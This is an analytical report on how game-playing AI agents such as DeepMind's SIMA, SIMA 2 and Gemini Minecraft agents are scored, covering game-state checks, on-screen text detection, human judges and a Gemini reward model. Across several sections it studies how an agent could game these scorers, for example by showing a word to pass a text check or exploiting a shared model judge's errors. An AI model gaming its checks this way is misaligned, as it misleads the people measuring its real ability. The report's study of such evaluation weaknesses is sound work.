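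The verdict is also all or nothing. The same run would have counted as a failure with a 24-hour limit, even though the team had lit its first portal after 1 hour and 42 minutes and opened the way to the dragon after 13 hours and 17 minutes. Faldor and colleagues therefore report when the team reached each of thirteen steps, much as Wang and colleagues did for tools. These steps let readers compare runs that never reach the dragon.

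The achievement also doesn't show how much each player contributed. The log lists the player that struck the final blow, but a teammate had destroyed six of the ten crystals, and another had worked out how to reach them.

A table that recorded only "dragon defeated" would make three quite different accomplishments look equal. Faldor and colleagues mention two earlier dragon kills from community projects. In one, a single Claude Opus 5 agent played on Normal difficulty with 37 ready-made Minecraft tools. The other used the Peaceful setting and a world chosen for fast play. The Gemini agents had only the standard library and its route planner, but they played on Easy, where monsters do less damage.

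Faldor and colleagues describe a single run, the first they launched, and acknowledge that it cannot show how reliably the setup succeeds. One success in one attempt is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 100%. They also note that Gemini already knew a great deal about Minecraft and Mineflayer. Mineflayer gave the agents information that human players lack, including the positions of blocks behind solid rock and the dragon's internal state. Playing from the screen image with a keyboard and mouse, as the SIMA agents do, remains much harder.

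## The first SIMA agent: game state, on-screen text and expert judges

SIMA, short for Scalable Instructable Multiworld Agent, was DeepMind's first attempt at a single agent that plays many games. In 2024 Abi Raad and colleagues tested it in seven environments. Researchers had built three of them, and in those a program could look up where every object was. The other four were commercial games, where the program or person scoring the agent had to rely almost entirely on the same screen image the agent saw.

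The agent learned by behavioural cloning from recordings of people, and it used STEVE-1's guidance technique to strengthen the effect of its instructions. Most requests, such as "climb the ladder", take about ten seconds to carry out. DeepMind has since replaced both the agent and the tests. The SIMA Team report that the 2024 agent succeeds less often on the newer, stricter tests, so its original percentages cannot be compared with SIMA 2's.

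### 1,485 tasks from saved games

*Modern Video Games as a Testbed for Developing Generalist AI Agents* (Marino, 2024), by one of SIMA's developers, describes a task as a starting state, an instruction and a success criterion. For "put the frying pan on the stove", the starting state would be a kitchen with a pan in it, and the criterion would be a test of whether the pan has reached the stove. The suite had 1,485 tasks. Google DeepMind's public announcement, *A generalist AI agent for 3D virtual environments* (2024), lists 600 basic skills. That number is lower presumably because one skill can appear in several tasks.

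For the tasks that people would judge, the developers listed common English verbs and added verbs that had come up while people played the games or tried out the agent. This led them to test things they might not have thought of had they started from what the agent could already do. The tasks range from "turn left" to "compare the crafting cost of antimatter and antimatter housing", which requires knowledge of one particular game, and "take the pitchfork from the person shoveling hay", which requires recognising someone by what they are doing. But a list of verbs doesn't show how often players would make each request, so the average over the tasks doesn't estimate how often a typical player would be satisfied.

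The developers sorted the tasks into nine skill categories, including movement, navigation, object management and resource gathering. Each task went into only one category, although most need several skills. Crafting an axe, for example, usually requires finding the right menu, so an agent that is bad with menus will get a low score for crafting even if it knows what to make.

### Hidden state and inexact restarts

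A commercial game keeps track of every tree and every item in the player's bag so that it can draw each frame, but it normally gives outside programs no way to read that information. Although DeepMind had agreements with the studios, Abi Raad and colleagues assumed they could not rely on privileged information about a game's state. A studio could in principle provide access, but the same work would be needed for every other game, and someone would still have to decide which arrangements of coordinates count as "a pile of rocks".

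Starting every attempt from the same situation was also difficult. The developers collected save files from expert play and wrote scripts to install a file, start the game, click through the main menu and load the saved position. Save files are made for resuming a game, so they may not record details such as which way each animal was walking. The games also run in real time and don't pause while the agent computes its next action. Two attempts from the same file may therefore begin with a deer in different places.

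Loading a task in a commercial game was also slower and more expensive than in a research environment. Abi Raad and colleagues ran several episodes per task in the research environments but only one in the games. They averaged the results over three separately trained copies of the agent. By comparison, the Playhouse test suite gave an agent ten attempts from the same exactly restored situation. A SIMA result for a single game task depends mostly on luck, but an average over hundreds of tasks can be informative.

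Delay is another source of error. The picture travels to the agent over a network and the key presses travel back, so an agent that makes the right choice can still act too late. To compensate, the developers trained the agent to predict actions slightly offset in time from the picture.

They also tried tests that don't need a running game. In one, they showed the agent a single picture with an instruction such as "jump" and checked which key it chose. This gave a useful early signal but did not reliably predict success on longer tasks. The probability the agent assigned to recorded human actions was at most weakly related to performance on anything beyond the most basic skills, and the same measure had already misled researchers in the Playhouse. The SIMA team therefore scored complete attempts in three ways.

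| Scorer | Where the developers used it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Game state | Playhouse, WorldLab, Construction Lab | "lift the green cube" |
| On-screen text | Mainly No Man's Sky and Valheim | "mine carbon" |
| Expert judges | The commercial games | "compare the crafting cost of antimatter and antimatter housing" |

The agent did better in Playhouse and WorldLab than in the commercial games. Abi Raad and colleagues attribute this to the games' greater complexity, which is plausible, but the scoring methods also differ. A percentage from a program that reads coordinates doesn't measure quite the same thing as one from a panel of strict judges, so the gap can't be attributed to the worlds alone.

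### Contact with the wrong object

In the research environments, a check can be as short as the one on Marino's slide, which counts the task as a success when a marker's vertical position is above zero. Other checks cover more complicated actions, such as attaching a part to the top of a large block or chopping carrots with a knife.

Many of these tasks included *distractors*, objects that the agent was supposed to leave alone. As in the Playhouse lifting tests, the agent failed immediately if it interacted with a wrong object. Without this rule, an agent told to "lift the green cube" when a blue cube stood beside it could ignore the colour and pass by lifting both in turn. Under the rule, that agent passes only if it happens to lift the green cube first.

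The developers built these scenes themselves, so they could limit false failures by placing the distractors where no sensible player needs to move them aside. They did not have that option in a commercial game.

In another kind of task, the program gave the agent one goal and then interrupted with a second. The agent failed if it carried on with the first. This tests whether an agent still responds to instructions after it has started acting, which a task with a single instruction cannot test.

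### "Mine carbon"

No Man's Sky and Valheim show a lot of on-screen text, including notices about collected resources. *Optical character recognition* (OCR) converts images of words into text that a program can compare with a list. SIMA's developers used it to score tasks such as "mine carbon", "open the exosuit menu" and, in Valheim, "collect raspberries". Sometimes they also required particular key presses or mouse actions.

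In No Man's Sky, the player explores planets with a hand-held tool. Its laser harvests carbon from trees and other plants, according to the game's own description in the No Man's Sky Wiki's *Carbon*. For "mine carbon", the scripts load a saved game and the agent receives the instruction. It walks to a plant, aims and holds down the mouse button. When the plant breaks up, the game shows the resource's name on screen, and the program finds the expected word and records a success without needing coordinates or a human observer.

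Abi Raad and colleagues do not publish the exact rule for this task. The table shows what could happen if the program looked for the word "carbon" anywhere on the screen.

| What happens | Verdict | Did the agent mine carbon? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent mines a plant and the notice appears | Success | Yes |
| The agent opens an inventory that already lists carbon | Success | No |
| The agent takes carbon out of a crate | Success | No, though the user may not mind |
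| The agent mines a plant, but the program misreads the word against bright leaves | Failure | Yes |

The second row is a false success and the last is a false failure. The crate is harder to classify. The No Man's Sky Wiki lists crates, purchases and gifts from friendly animals as ways to get resources. Someone who said "mine carbon" because they needed carbon would probably be happy with the crate, but someone who wanted to see the agent use its laser would not.

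A stricter rule helps with some of these cases. The program could handle the inventory case by reading only the part of the screen where notices appear, and the crate case by requiring the agent to have fired the laser. But each added condition can rule out a legitimate method. For example, players can also harvest plants by shooting them from a starship, which Sportskeeda recommends for speed, and a check for the hand-held laser would fail anyone who did that.

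The result also depends on how the program compares words. The game has a second resource, condensed carbon, which comes from red crystals. If an agent mined one of these crystals, a program that accepts any text containing "carbon" would pass it, while one that requires an exact match, like the "raspberries" check on Marino's slide, would fail it. Either result could be wrong, depending on what the user needs the carbon for. Condensed carbon would satisfy a user who wants to recharge the mining laser, which runs on both substances according to Twinfinite's *Learn What the Important Resources Are*, but not a user who needs ordinary carbon for a recipe.

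Marino calls the checks on game state "accurate" and the checks on screen text "reasonably accurate". Neither he nor Abi Raad and colleagues give error rates.

Even a program that read the on-screen text perfectly could detect only what the game's designers chose to announce. They wrote the notices to help players keep track of supplies and quests, so the tasks that can be scored this way tend to involve collecting things and opening menus. Many other games show much less text.

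### Judges who know the game

For everything else, human judges watched recordings of the agent. Each judge had played the relevant game for at least 16 hours, often over several weeks. Someone new to No Man's Sky could tell whether the agent had turned left, but might not know whether it had opened the right menu to find the cost of antimatter.

Five judges usually rated each video. Abi Raad and colleagues told them to be strict and to fail an episode if the agent did irrelevant things first, even if it then completed the task.

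The programs that read screen text had no such general rule. Suppose an agent opens two menus, closes them and then mines a plant. The program passes the attempt because the notice appears, but a judge who followed the instructions would fail it. The overall score for No Man's Sky combines results from the programs and the judges, so it depends partly on which tasks had a notice.

#### From five ratings to one score

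Abi Raad and colleagues do not say how they combined the five ratings. The SIMA Team also collected five ratings per video for SIMA 2 and does not say how it combined them, explaining only that raters do not always agree. Either group could have taken the majority verdict, averaged the ratings, or required all five judges to pass the attempt.

The choice can make a large difference. Suppose the judges decide independently, and each has a 90% chance of passing the agent in half of the episodes, a 60% chance in a fifth of them, and a 10% chance in the rest. These figures are invented, and the expected success rates below were calculated from them for this report.

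| Rule | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Average of the five ratings | 60% |
| At least three of five judges pass the episode | 63% |
| All five judges pass the episode | 31% |

Averaging and majority voting give similar totals here, though they score individual attempts differently. If three of five judges pass an attempt, it counts as a full success under majority voting and as 0.6 of a success under averaging. Requiring unanimity would cut the score in half.

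Abi Raad and colleagues note that a score of 100% may be out of reach because judges disagree about the more ambiguous tasks, but this doesn't settle how the judges' ratings were combined. The remark would certainly be true under averaging or unanimity, but it could also be true under majority voting, since three judges might read an ambiguous instruction differently from the player.

The SIMA paper also does not report how often the judges agreed. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), which concerns agents that operate phones, reports that two to four graduate students labelled each of 931 attempts and that any two of them agreed 88.4% of the time. When they disagreed, they discussed the attempt and settled on a label. A confident annotator can persuade the others in such a discussion, but readers at least know how the students reached the final labels.

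As with BASALT's judges, no way of combining the ratings removes a bias that all five judges share. Experts in a game may share several. For example, they know the quickest way to do most things and may regard a slower way as a mistake.

### The agent without language

The tasks include some controls for language conditionality, meaning whether the agent's behavior depends on its instructions. Their scenes allow different actions, ideally with several instructions given from the same starting state, and the research environments add distractors and interruptions.

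Abi Raad and colleagues also repeated a control from the Playhouse by training an agent that received no language in training or in the tests. It learned from the same games what people tend to do in a given scene. Google DeepMind describes its behaviour as "appropriate but aimless". For example, it might gather resources, as players often do, when the instruction was to walk somewhere.

The success rate of the agent without language is a floor, an estimate of how often an agent can pass the tests through plausible play alone. In each environment, Google DeepMind divided an agent's success rate by that of a specialist trained only there, so a score of 100% means the agent did as well as the specialist. The agent without language scored just over 30% and SIMA about 165%, and the difference was statistically significant in every environment. Marino adds that the tests depended on language to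 varying degrees, so the floor was higher in some environments than in others.

This control is easy to run and interpret, but it can miss an agent that uses some of the words and ignores the rest. Told to take the pitchfork from the person shovelling hay, such an agent might react only to "pitchfork" and grab the nearest one. It would still do much better than an agent given no instruction, and the whole advantage would be counted as evidence of following instructions. To find the fault, testers would need a second pitchfork in the scene and a second instruction that differs only in the part the agent ignores.

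Another limitation is that the developers trained the agent without language only once, compared with three times for SIMA. The gap between the two agents' scores is so large that this hardly affects the overall conclusion, but it makes the exact score of the agent without language less certain.

### People, SIMA and the floor in No Man's Sky

For a human baseline, Abi Raad and colleagues chose an additional set of tasks in No Man's Sky, from "walk forward" to "use the analysis visor to identify new animals". The human players had experience with the game and had taken part in collecting training data. The same judges rated people and agents, without being told that some of the recordings showed people. This matters because a judge who knew that a person was playing might assume there was a good reason for an odd detour.

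The human players succeeded in 60% of the tasks, SIMA in 34% and the agent without language in 11%. By a calculation made here, SIMA therefore reached 34/60, or 57%, of the human score. If the floor is subtracted from both, the share becomes

(34 − 11)/(60 − 11) = 23/49,

or about 47%.

The second figure better measures how far SIMA had come in following instructions, because it gives no credit for what an agent would have achieved without them. However, subtracting 11 points from the human score assumes that people would also have passed those tasks without instructions, and they might have acted quite differently from the agent. The two percentages are best read as a range. Abi Raad and colleagues do not say how many tasks the set contained, so the statistical uncertainty is hard to work out from the published rates.

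The human score of 60% is surprisingly low for experienced players whose tasks included walking forward. Abi Raad and colleagues present it as a sign of how hard the tasks are and how strict the judging was. A better player would score higher on hard tasks, but might still lose points with strict judges for a habit that has nothing to do with skill.

### Opening a menu first

Some of the human failures appear to have come from the rule on irrelevant actions. One player, told to "recharge the mining beam", first opened the starship menu and performed an action there. Another, told to "mine oxygen", scanned the area and then switched to analysis mode.

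Both players may have had good reasons. The beam needs carbon, and the first player might have been checking whether there was any on the ship. Oxygen-rich plants are less common than ordinary ones, so the second player might have been looking for one. Or both might have been fiddling with the controls. The judges could not tell which from the video, so they had to decide whether an action was irrelevant without knowing its purpose.

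#### The case for the rule

A user who tells an agent to walk forward wants it to do so immediately. If it first opens the inventory and jumps twice, the user may reasonably feel that it did not follow the instruction, even though it ended up in the right place.

The rule also stops an agent from succeeding by running through its habits. An agent that always walks forward, then jumps, then opens the inventory and then mines the nearest plant would pass on any of those four instructions if judges considered only the result. Under the strict rule, it passes only when the instruction is to walk forward. A lenient standard would therefore tend to raise the score of the agent without language, which also does many common things that nobody asked for, and the scores would be a weaker measure of whether an agent understood the words.

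Chaining is perhaps the most practical reason. The developers trained SIMA on short tasks so that a user, or a language model, could combine them into longer ones. A stray action can spoil the next step. If the agent leaves a menu open, "walk forward" may do nothing because the game sends the key press to the menu. If stray actions disrupt 10% of steps, a sequence of ten steps has only a 35% chance of avoiding disruption. The SIMA Team later also limited what the agent may do after it finishes a task.

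#### The case against it

The instruction "Recharge the mining beam" requires a charged beam, but not the shortest route to one. Most people who gave it would be satisfied with a player who looked in a menu first, so failing that player is a false failure by the standard of what the speaker meant. A user who also cares about speed or directness can say so, which would give the judges an instruction to apply.

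The rule also affects how SIMA compares with people, but the published rates don't show whether it raises or lowers SIMA's share of the human score. They do not separate attempts that failed for irrelevant actions from attempts that never reached the goal. If more lenient judges had passed a quarter of the human failures and none of SIMA's, people would have scored 70%, and SIMA's share of the human score would have fallen from 57% to 49%. If the judges had passed a quarter of the failures on both sides, SIMA would have scored 50.5%, and its share would have risen to 72%.

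Recording two marks would have avoided this problem. *RDA* (2026), which concerns simulated robots, reports a success rate that depends only on whether the robot achieved the goal. Separately, a vision-language model watches the video and rates from 1 to 5 how accurately the robot's actions match the instruction. If SIMA had been scored this way, the player who opened the starship menu would have received a success and a low mark for directness. Developers who wanted to chain commands could still have chosen agents that scored well on both.

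There is also evidence that an agent's process is harder to judge than its result. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) compares automatic verdicts with human labels for both. Agreement was lower for process than for outcome in all three settings, which the paper attributes to process being more subjective to judge. The SIMA judges were people watching games, so their agreement may have followed a different pattern. If it was similar, the rule on irrelevant actions added a relatively unreliable judgement to one that the judges could make fairly well, and the two could not be separated afterwards because the judges gave only a single mark of success or failure.

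## SIMA 2: stricter checks and Gemini as judge

DeepMind announced SIMA 2 in November 2025 and published a full report in December. It built the agent by further training Gemini Flash-Lite, one of Google's faster Gemini models, on recorded gameplay. Unlike the first SIMA agent, SIMA 2 can reason in words before it acts, talk to the user, and follow instructions that include pictures. DeepMind still scored the agent using game state, on-screen text and human raters, as in the first SIMA project, but made the automatic checks stricter. It also had a Gemini model rate videos of the agent, and used those ratings both to train the agent and to measure its improvement.

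### Text that stays, hands that stop

Under the old rules, a program could record a success as soon as it detected the expected words on the screen. The SIMA Team now requires the words to stay on the screen for several seconds where the task allows it. Some tasks now also limit how many actions the agent may perform after completing them. The suite now also has many more sequences of instructions, in which the agent receives each instruction after completing the previous one and succeeds only if it completes them all.

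Suppose the instruction is "open the map". The table shows three versions of the episode, with invented thresholds of three seconds and five actions.

| What the agent does | Words appear once | Words stay for three seconds | At most five further actions as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the map and waits | Success | Success | Success |
| Flicks through every menu, showing the map for half a second | Success | Failure | Failure |
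| Opens the map, leaves it open and clicks on it twenty times | Success | Success | Failure |

An agent that flicks through every menu will eventually show the map, whatever the user asked for, so the old rule wrongly counted it as successful. The third case is less clear. The clicks might not bother a user who only wanted to look at the map, but they might have moved the map or opened something else before the user's next instruction, such as "walk to the lake". The SIMA Team want to know whether the agent recognises that it has finished, and whether users can easily give it one task after another.

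In 2024, human judges failed agents for taking irrelevant actions before reaching the goal. The new limit applies to actions taken after the goal is reached, so an agent can still pass the program's check if it opens two wrong menus on the way there.

Requiring the text to stay on the screen doesn't remove every false success either. If the task is to mine carbon and the agent opens an inventory that already lists carbon, the word will stay there for as long as the agent stands still. The rule would also wrongly fail an agent that picks berries if the game's notice fades after a second, which is presumably why the team apply it only to some tasks.

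Under the third rule, an agent told to "open the map", "place a waypoint" and "close the map" scores zero if it completes the first two steps but can't close the map. If these were three separate tasks, it would score two out of three. All-or-nothing scoring also widens the gap between agents. If steps are independent, an agent that completes 87% of single steps completes about 66% of three-step sequences, while one that completes 68% of single steps completes about 31%. The first agent's success rate is less than a third higher on single steps but about twice as high on sequences.

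### Why SIMA 1 scored lower

The first SIMA agent scored lower on the new suite, although the agent itself hadn't changed. Besides the new rules, the SIMA Team mentions a wider set of environments and more complex instructions in its announcement. Complex wording was especially hard for SIMA 1, which had learned language from scratch and knew only the vocabulary of its annotated recordings. DeepMind doesn't publish how much each change contributed to the drop. Rescoring the old agent's videos under both the old and new rules would have isolated the effect of the rules on persistence and the action limit.

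The rules may also favour SIMA 2 for a reason unrelated to how well it understands instructions. Its developers prepared a small set of training examples in which Gemini added reasoning and dialogue to human play. The examples included moments with no action, so that the agent would learn to stay still after finishing a task. The new suite tests this habit. Training for it is useful and legitimate, but it may account for some of the gap between the two agents.

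### SIMA 1, SIMA 2 and people

A chart in DeepMind's announcement shows the overall success rates on the games used in training. SiliconANGLE (2025) gives them as 31% for SIMA 1, 65% for SIMA 2 and 71% for people. SIMA 2 therefore reached 92% of the human rate, compared with 44% for SIMA 1.

The technical report separates the tasks that human raters scored, in six commercial games, from those that programs scored, in all ten training environments. Under both kinds of scoring, SIMA 2 roughly doubled SIMA 1's success rate and came close to the human rate. This agreement is reassuring, because an agent exploiting a loophole in a text check would not normally fool five people watching a video. But the raters and programs judged different tasks, so the results do not show that they would agree about a single episode.

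#### What the time limits do

The human players in this comparison all knew the games well, but they often ran out of time on tasks, some of which allowed only three seconds. The SIMA Team attributes this to inattention at the start, connection delays, and the difficulty of using menus as fluidly as the agent does. The team therefore reports human results both with and without the agents' time limits, and treats the results without limits as a rough upper bound on performance.

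The timed human score compares people and agents under the same conditions, while the untimed score is a better guide to how many of the tasks a competent player can do at all. The caption in DeepMind's announcement does not specify which of the two the 71% is. If it is the timed score, and people would have reached 85% without a limit (an invented figure), SIMA 2's success rate would be 92% of the timed human rate but only 76% of the untimed one.

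Time limits matter most in combat, where people improved substantially without them. To hunt a deer in Valheim, a player usually has to crouch, approach from downwind and strike quickly, and if the deer bolts, the chase depends partly on luck. SIMA 2 was still weak at combat and gathering resources, but it nearly matched people at interacting with the environment and handling objects.

The agent also received each sequence one instruction at a time, whereas human players saw the whole list at the start and had to work through it in order. Players could plan ahead, but they could also lose time reading or forget a step.

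#### Models that understand but cannot play

The SIMA Team also gave the program-scored tasks to Gemini models that had not been trained on gameplay. Despite considerable work on the prompts, Flash-Lite succeeded in 3.2% of the tasks and the larger Gemini Pro in 7.0%. These models understand instructions like "open the map", so the tasks must also require skill at playing.

The SIMA 2 report does not include the agent without language that the first SIMA project used as a control. The stricter rules probably make it harder to pass by aimless play, because an agent that wanders through menus seldom stops on the right one, but nobody has published how often this kind of play passes. Without that rate, readers cannot tell how much of the 65% depended on the language instructions.

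### Games that SIMA 2 had never played

For a harder test of generalisation, the team chose two environments absent from the agent's gameplay training. They were ASKA, a game about building a Viking village that was released in early access in June 2024, and a set of 50 MineDojo task types in Minecraft, each tried from 15 starting conditions. SIMA 2 beat SIMA 1 by more than ten percentage points in both. In MineDojo, SIMA 2 completed tasks from 26 of the 50 types, while SIMA 1 completed tasks from only two, harvesting dirt and fighting spiders.

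The count of 26 measures breadth, not reliability. If one success in 15 attempts was enough for a type to count, an agent that succeeded 5% of the time would have a 54% chance of being credited with that type. An agent with only one success in each of the 26 types would have an average success rate of 3.5% overall.

The experienced players who provided the other baselines would have had an unfair advantage here, so the team recruited gamers who had never played either game. The team gave these newcomers written instructions on the controls and basic mechanics, and measured their first attempts because people learned a game's mechanics and layout within two or three tasks. The newcomers succeeded in roughly 19% of attempts on 16 MineDojo tasks and 32% on 25 ASKA tasks.

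Those rates match three successes in 16 attempts for MineDojo and eight in 25 for ASKA, although the SIMA Team do not give the number of attempts. If each task was attempted once, the 95% intervals would be about 7% to 43% for MineDojo and 17% to 52% for ASKA. The SIMA Team conclude that the agent's initial ability is approaching that of a newcomer, and a more precise claim would be hard to defend with so little human data.

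"Newcomer" also means something different for the agent than for a person. Gemini's training had covered a great deal about Minecraft before SIMA 2 played the game, and the team chose MineDojo partly to test how well the agent could use that knowledge. A person who has never played Minecraft may not know that mining stone requires a pickaxe. The comparison is fairer in ASKA, which is more recent and less widely discussed.

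The SIMA Team warn against overinterpreting direct comparisons with people. People more often failed because they ran out of time, while agents more often failed because they explored badly. Doubling the time limit might therefore help people a lot and the agent very little. A person and an agent with the same success rate could have quite different chances of finishing the task given more time.

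### Abilities shown without a score

The SIMA 2 report presents much of what is new in the agent only through examples. The agent answers questions by going to look, follows instructions in emojis, and can ask the user to clarify an ambiguous request. In No Man's Sky, a user asked it to inspect some egg-shaped objects and report what they were made of. It walked to one, read the on-screen text and replied that they seemed to be plants containing carbon.

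In one example, a user told a combination of SIMA 2 and Gemini Pro to do the opposite of every instruction that followed. When the user then said to jump, the agent correctly stayed on the ground. An ordinary scripted check that looked for a jump would have recorded a failure. To score the response correctly, the check would need the earlier instruction as context, which a person listening to the conversation would have.

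These demonstrations show that the agent can do such things at least once, but not how often it misunderstands a sketch or asks a needless question. The scored suite mostly covers text instructions to do things in the game.

### Rewards from the same kind of check

After imitation training, the SIMA Team used reinforcement learning on *verifiable tasks*. Each consists of a starting state, an instruction, and a function that checks whether the agent succeeded. The agent received a reward for completing a task or correctly answering a question about the scene. Some tasks gave extra rewards meant to make the agent follow instructions better.

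Most of the tasks came from contractors, whom DeepMind placed in random game states and asked to explore and suggest things to do. The team found more by running the success functions over recordings of human play. When a function detected that a player had achieved something, the team paired that moment with a nearby earlier or later state to create a task. They kept only tasks that a person could finish within the time limit.

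The automatic tests have the same three parts. They start from saved games that are absent from the training data, so the agent cannot pass by memorising a route to a particular tree. But the SIMA Team do not say whether training and testing share instructions or success functions. If both use a text check for "gather wood", the agent might learn in training that opening a chest of wood satisfies the check and then do the same in the test, which new starting states would not expose.

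Two results suggest that such tricks do not explain most of the improvement. SIMA 2's advantage was about as large on tasks judged by human raters, which probably weren't used in this stage of training because success functions for them would be hard to write. SIMA 2 also beat SIMA 1 in ASKA and MineDojo, both of which the team excluded from this stage.

A more direct test would have both programs and human raters score the agent before and after reinforcement learning. If its automatic scores rose by 15 points but its human ratings by only three, most of the gain in the automatic scores would probably come from learning to pass the checks. The report makes a before-and-after comparison for written tests of coding, mathematics and science, but not for the games.

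### A score from 0 to 100

Success functions take work to write, and a new game has none. To improve in such a game without more human recordings, the agent needs a supply of tasks and a way to score its attempts. The SIMA Team used Gemini models for both.

The first is the *task setter*, which proposes an instruction that the agent can probably carry out in the current situation. It can also use the agent's past results to focus on weak skills. The second is the *reward model*, which scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100 according to a written rubric. The team then trains the agent on the scored attempts and repeats the cycle.

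The rubric covers several aspects of performance, including whether the agent completed the task and whether it did so directly, without unnecessary actions. A score of 50 or more counts as a success. Combining completion and directness in one number makes that label ambiguous. Suppose, for illustration, that completion is worth up to 60 points and directness up to 40. An agent that wanders around the village before reaching the right building scores 60 and succeeds. An agent that walks straight towards the building but stops halfway could score 70, with 30 for completion and 40 for directness, and also succeed. A rubric could prevent this by capping the score of an unfinished task, but the SIMA Team publish neither the rubric nor its weights.

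#### What preference pairs can check

To develop the rubric, the team adjusted the prompt until Gemini's scores agreed with human judgments about which of two recorded attempts was better, using a small set of such pairs. This is a sensible way to check whether Gemini ranks attempts correctly, but it cannot show that 50 is the right threshold.

| Attempt | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Completes the task directly | 80 | 90 |
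| Completes it after a detour | 45 | 70 |
| Stops just short | 30 | 55 |
| Wanders off | 10 | 20 |

These two imaginary judges agree on every pair of attempts, and a person who preferred the attempts in that order would agree with both. Yet Judge A counts one success and Judge B counts three. The agent completed the task twice, so A wrongly failed one attempt and B wrongly passed one. The order of the attempts therefore doesn't show how many succeeded, and BASALT's ratings had the same limitation.

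The SIMA Team could have checked the threshold against the human yes-or-no verdicts they had collected on recorded attempts. They had also collected comparisons, and they mention calibrating reward models as one purpose of these judgements. But they describe using only the comparisons for the rubric, and they do not report how many there were or how often Gemini agreed with people. Even a good result would be uncertain with a small set. Agreement on 40 of 50 comparisons, for example, would be compatible with a true rate from about 67% to 89%, and it would probably overstate the true rate if the team had chosen the prompt because it did well on those same comparisons.

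The report's appendices list the skill categories, give more examples of SIMA 2 working with Gemini Pro, and illustrate what the agent learned in ASKA. They don't compare the reward model's scores with human verdicts either.

### One judge for training and results

In the first ASKA experiment, the team left out the task setter and used a fixed set of tasks, such as "gather the berries", "extinguish the campfire" and "open the workshop hut menu". At the start, SIMA 2 scored above 50 on fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds of training, it scored above 50 on all of them, and its average score was higher than that of people with hours of experience in the game.

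Gemini provided the scores for training, for the final results and for the human players. If q is the real quality of an attempt and e is the judge's error, the judge gives

s = q + e,

and the average improvement that it reports is

Δs = Δq + Δe.

Training rewards a high s, which the agent can achieve by playing better or by doing more of whatever the judge overrates. Random errors in the judge's scores mostly average out, but consistent errors do not. For example, if the judge gave extra points whenever an agent stopped in front of a large wooden structure, the agent could learn to stop there, and the published curve would rise even if the agent played no better.

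Robots that Schroeder and colleagues trained on Gemini's rewards often had this problem. But the robots began with random behaviour, while SIMA 2 began as a competent player, so it had less need to find odd ways of earning a reward.

The comparison with people is especially hard to interpret because the agent had trained for several rounds on this judge's scores and the people had not. A person who glanced around before walking to the rain collector might lose points for directness without being any worse at finding it. The agent's higher average may reflect greater skill, a closer fit to the rubric, or both.

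An average score above 50 on every task also doesn't mean the agent always succeeded. If half of its attempts at a task scored 90 and the other half scored 20, the average would be 55. The share of attempts that passed would have been more informative.

DeepMind could have used another scorer, because its test suite already had text checks for ASKA. These checks suit tasks such as "Open the workshop hut menu", and running them on the agent before and after its training with Gemini would have shown whether it really improved at menu tasks. For tasks involving berries and campfires, five human raters could have watched a sample of videos without knowing which version of the agent each one showed. The SIMA 2 report includes neither comparison.

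#### New streets, same judge

The team repeated the experiment in worlds generated by Genie 3, a DeepMind model that produces an explorable scene from a description or picture. They trained the agent on tasks in urban scenes, such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop, and tested it on tasks in natural scenes, such as going to a red mushroom. Scores rose on nearly all the training tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the test tasks.

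The separate test scenes are a useful addition to the ASKA design because they make it unlikely that the agent merely memorised where things were. But Gemini judged the natural scenes too, and an agent that had learned to exploit one of Gemini's mistakes in a street might do the same in a forest.

An independent program can't score the agent in these generated worlds, because there may be no record of the mushroom apart from what the model produces. A conventional game stores the mushroom's position somewhere, even if outsiders can't read it. If the mushroom turns into a red flower as the agent approaches, even a person might not know how to score the attempt. Human raters watching the videos would still have been an independent check on Gemini.

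### A shelter within an hour

The second ASKA experiment used the task setter, which the team prompted to focus on gathering, crafting, building and using menus, skills a player needs to progress. SIMA 2 had struggled with ASKA's crafting menu because it was unlike those in the training games, but the agent learned to use it after the task setter focused on that skill.

To test the self-trained agent, a person gave it step-by-step instructions for advancing through ASKA's technology tree. Within an hour, it built a shelter and got much further than SIMA 1 or the original SIMA 2.

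This is better evidence than the rising scores because ASKA's own rules determine whether the player has the materials for a shelter and whether it gets built. An agent that had only learned to get high scores from Gemini would have accomplished nothing in the game by the end of the hour. SIMA 2's experience in ASKA came entirely from its own attempts, so the rewards must have been accurate enough to teach it some real skills.

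The test is much weaker evidence of the size of the improvement. The SIMA Team do not report how many runs they made, and the result of a single run could depend on where the nearest trees were. The person giving instructions may also have influenced the result. Playhouse setters gave easier requests to weaker agents, and someone who knows which version is playing may be quicker to rephrase an instruction for one than for another. The test also did not cover the fixed tasks, so it cannot confirm that the agent became better than experienced people at gathering berries or finding a rain collector.

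The task setter, agent and reward model also all come from Gemini, so they may share misconceptions. If Gemini mistook an ordinary barrel for a rain collector, the task setter could ask the agent to approach the rain collector, the agent could walk to the barrel, and the reward model could approve. The mistake would go unnoticed until a person asked for water. In the technology-tree test, a human setter and the game's rules could reveal such a mistake, but only for objects needed on the way to a shelter. People supplied the fixed tasks, so the task setter could not introduce the mistake there, but the judge still could.

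### DeepMind's work since, and a rival's

DeepMind's most convincing result in a game during 2026 was the Gemini 4 agents' defeat of Minecraft's dragon, which could be confirmed from the server log without relying on a model's rating. Faldor and colleagues describe the Observer as another instance of the players' model, instructed to check the players' claims against the record before reporting them. It could therefore have shared the players' blind spots, just as SIMA 2's judge could. The agents also had explicit instructions not to exploit flaws in the environment or its evaluation.

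*Lumine 2* (Zou, 2026), a more recent paper from outside DeepMind, reports on an agent that, like SIMA 2, plays from the screen. Using only pixels, keyboard and mouse, the agent finished the main story of Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 hours. It also completed the story of the game's expansion, which was absent from its training. SIMA 2's closest equivalent was a test in The Gunk, an unfamiliar game, where a person guided it through the first 15 to 20 minutes and then stopped the test. The SIMA Team had listed precise control among the open problems, but Zou finds that control is no longer the main bottleneck and that recurring failures come from memory and from learning during play.

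Reaching the end of a game's story is a good measure of playing ability because it is easy to recognise and hard to do by accident. But the game sets the objectives, so completing them shows little about whether the agent would obey a player who wanted it to leave the story and collect wood.

DeepMind has also continued to develop generated worlds. In October, *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced a new version that lets Gemini models steer events in the simulation. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page lists teaching new skills to agents like SIMA as a future application. If DeepMind used SIMA 2's training method there, Gemini would help run the world as well as set the tasks, act and judge. The page also lists several limits: objects can change over time, legible text often appears only if the user's description included it, and a session lasts about a minute. These limits would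 make checks based on on-screen text unreliable and an hour-long test like the one in ASKA impossible.

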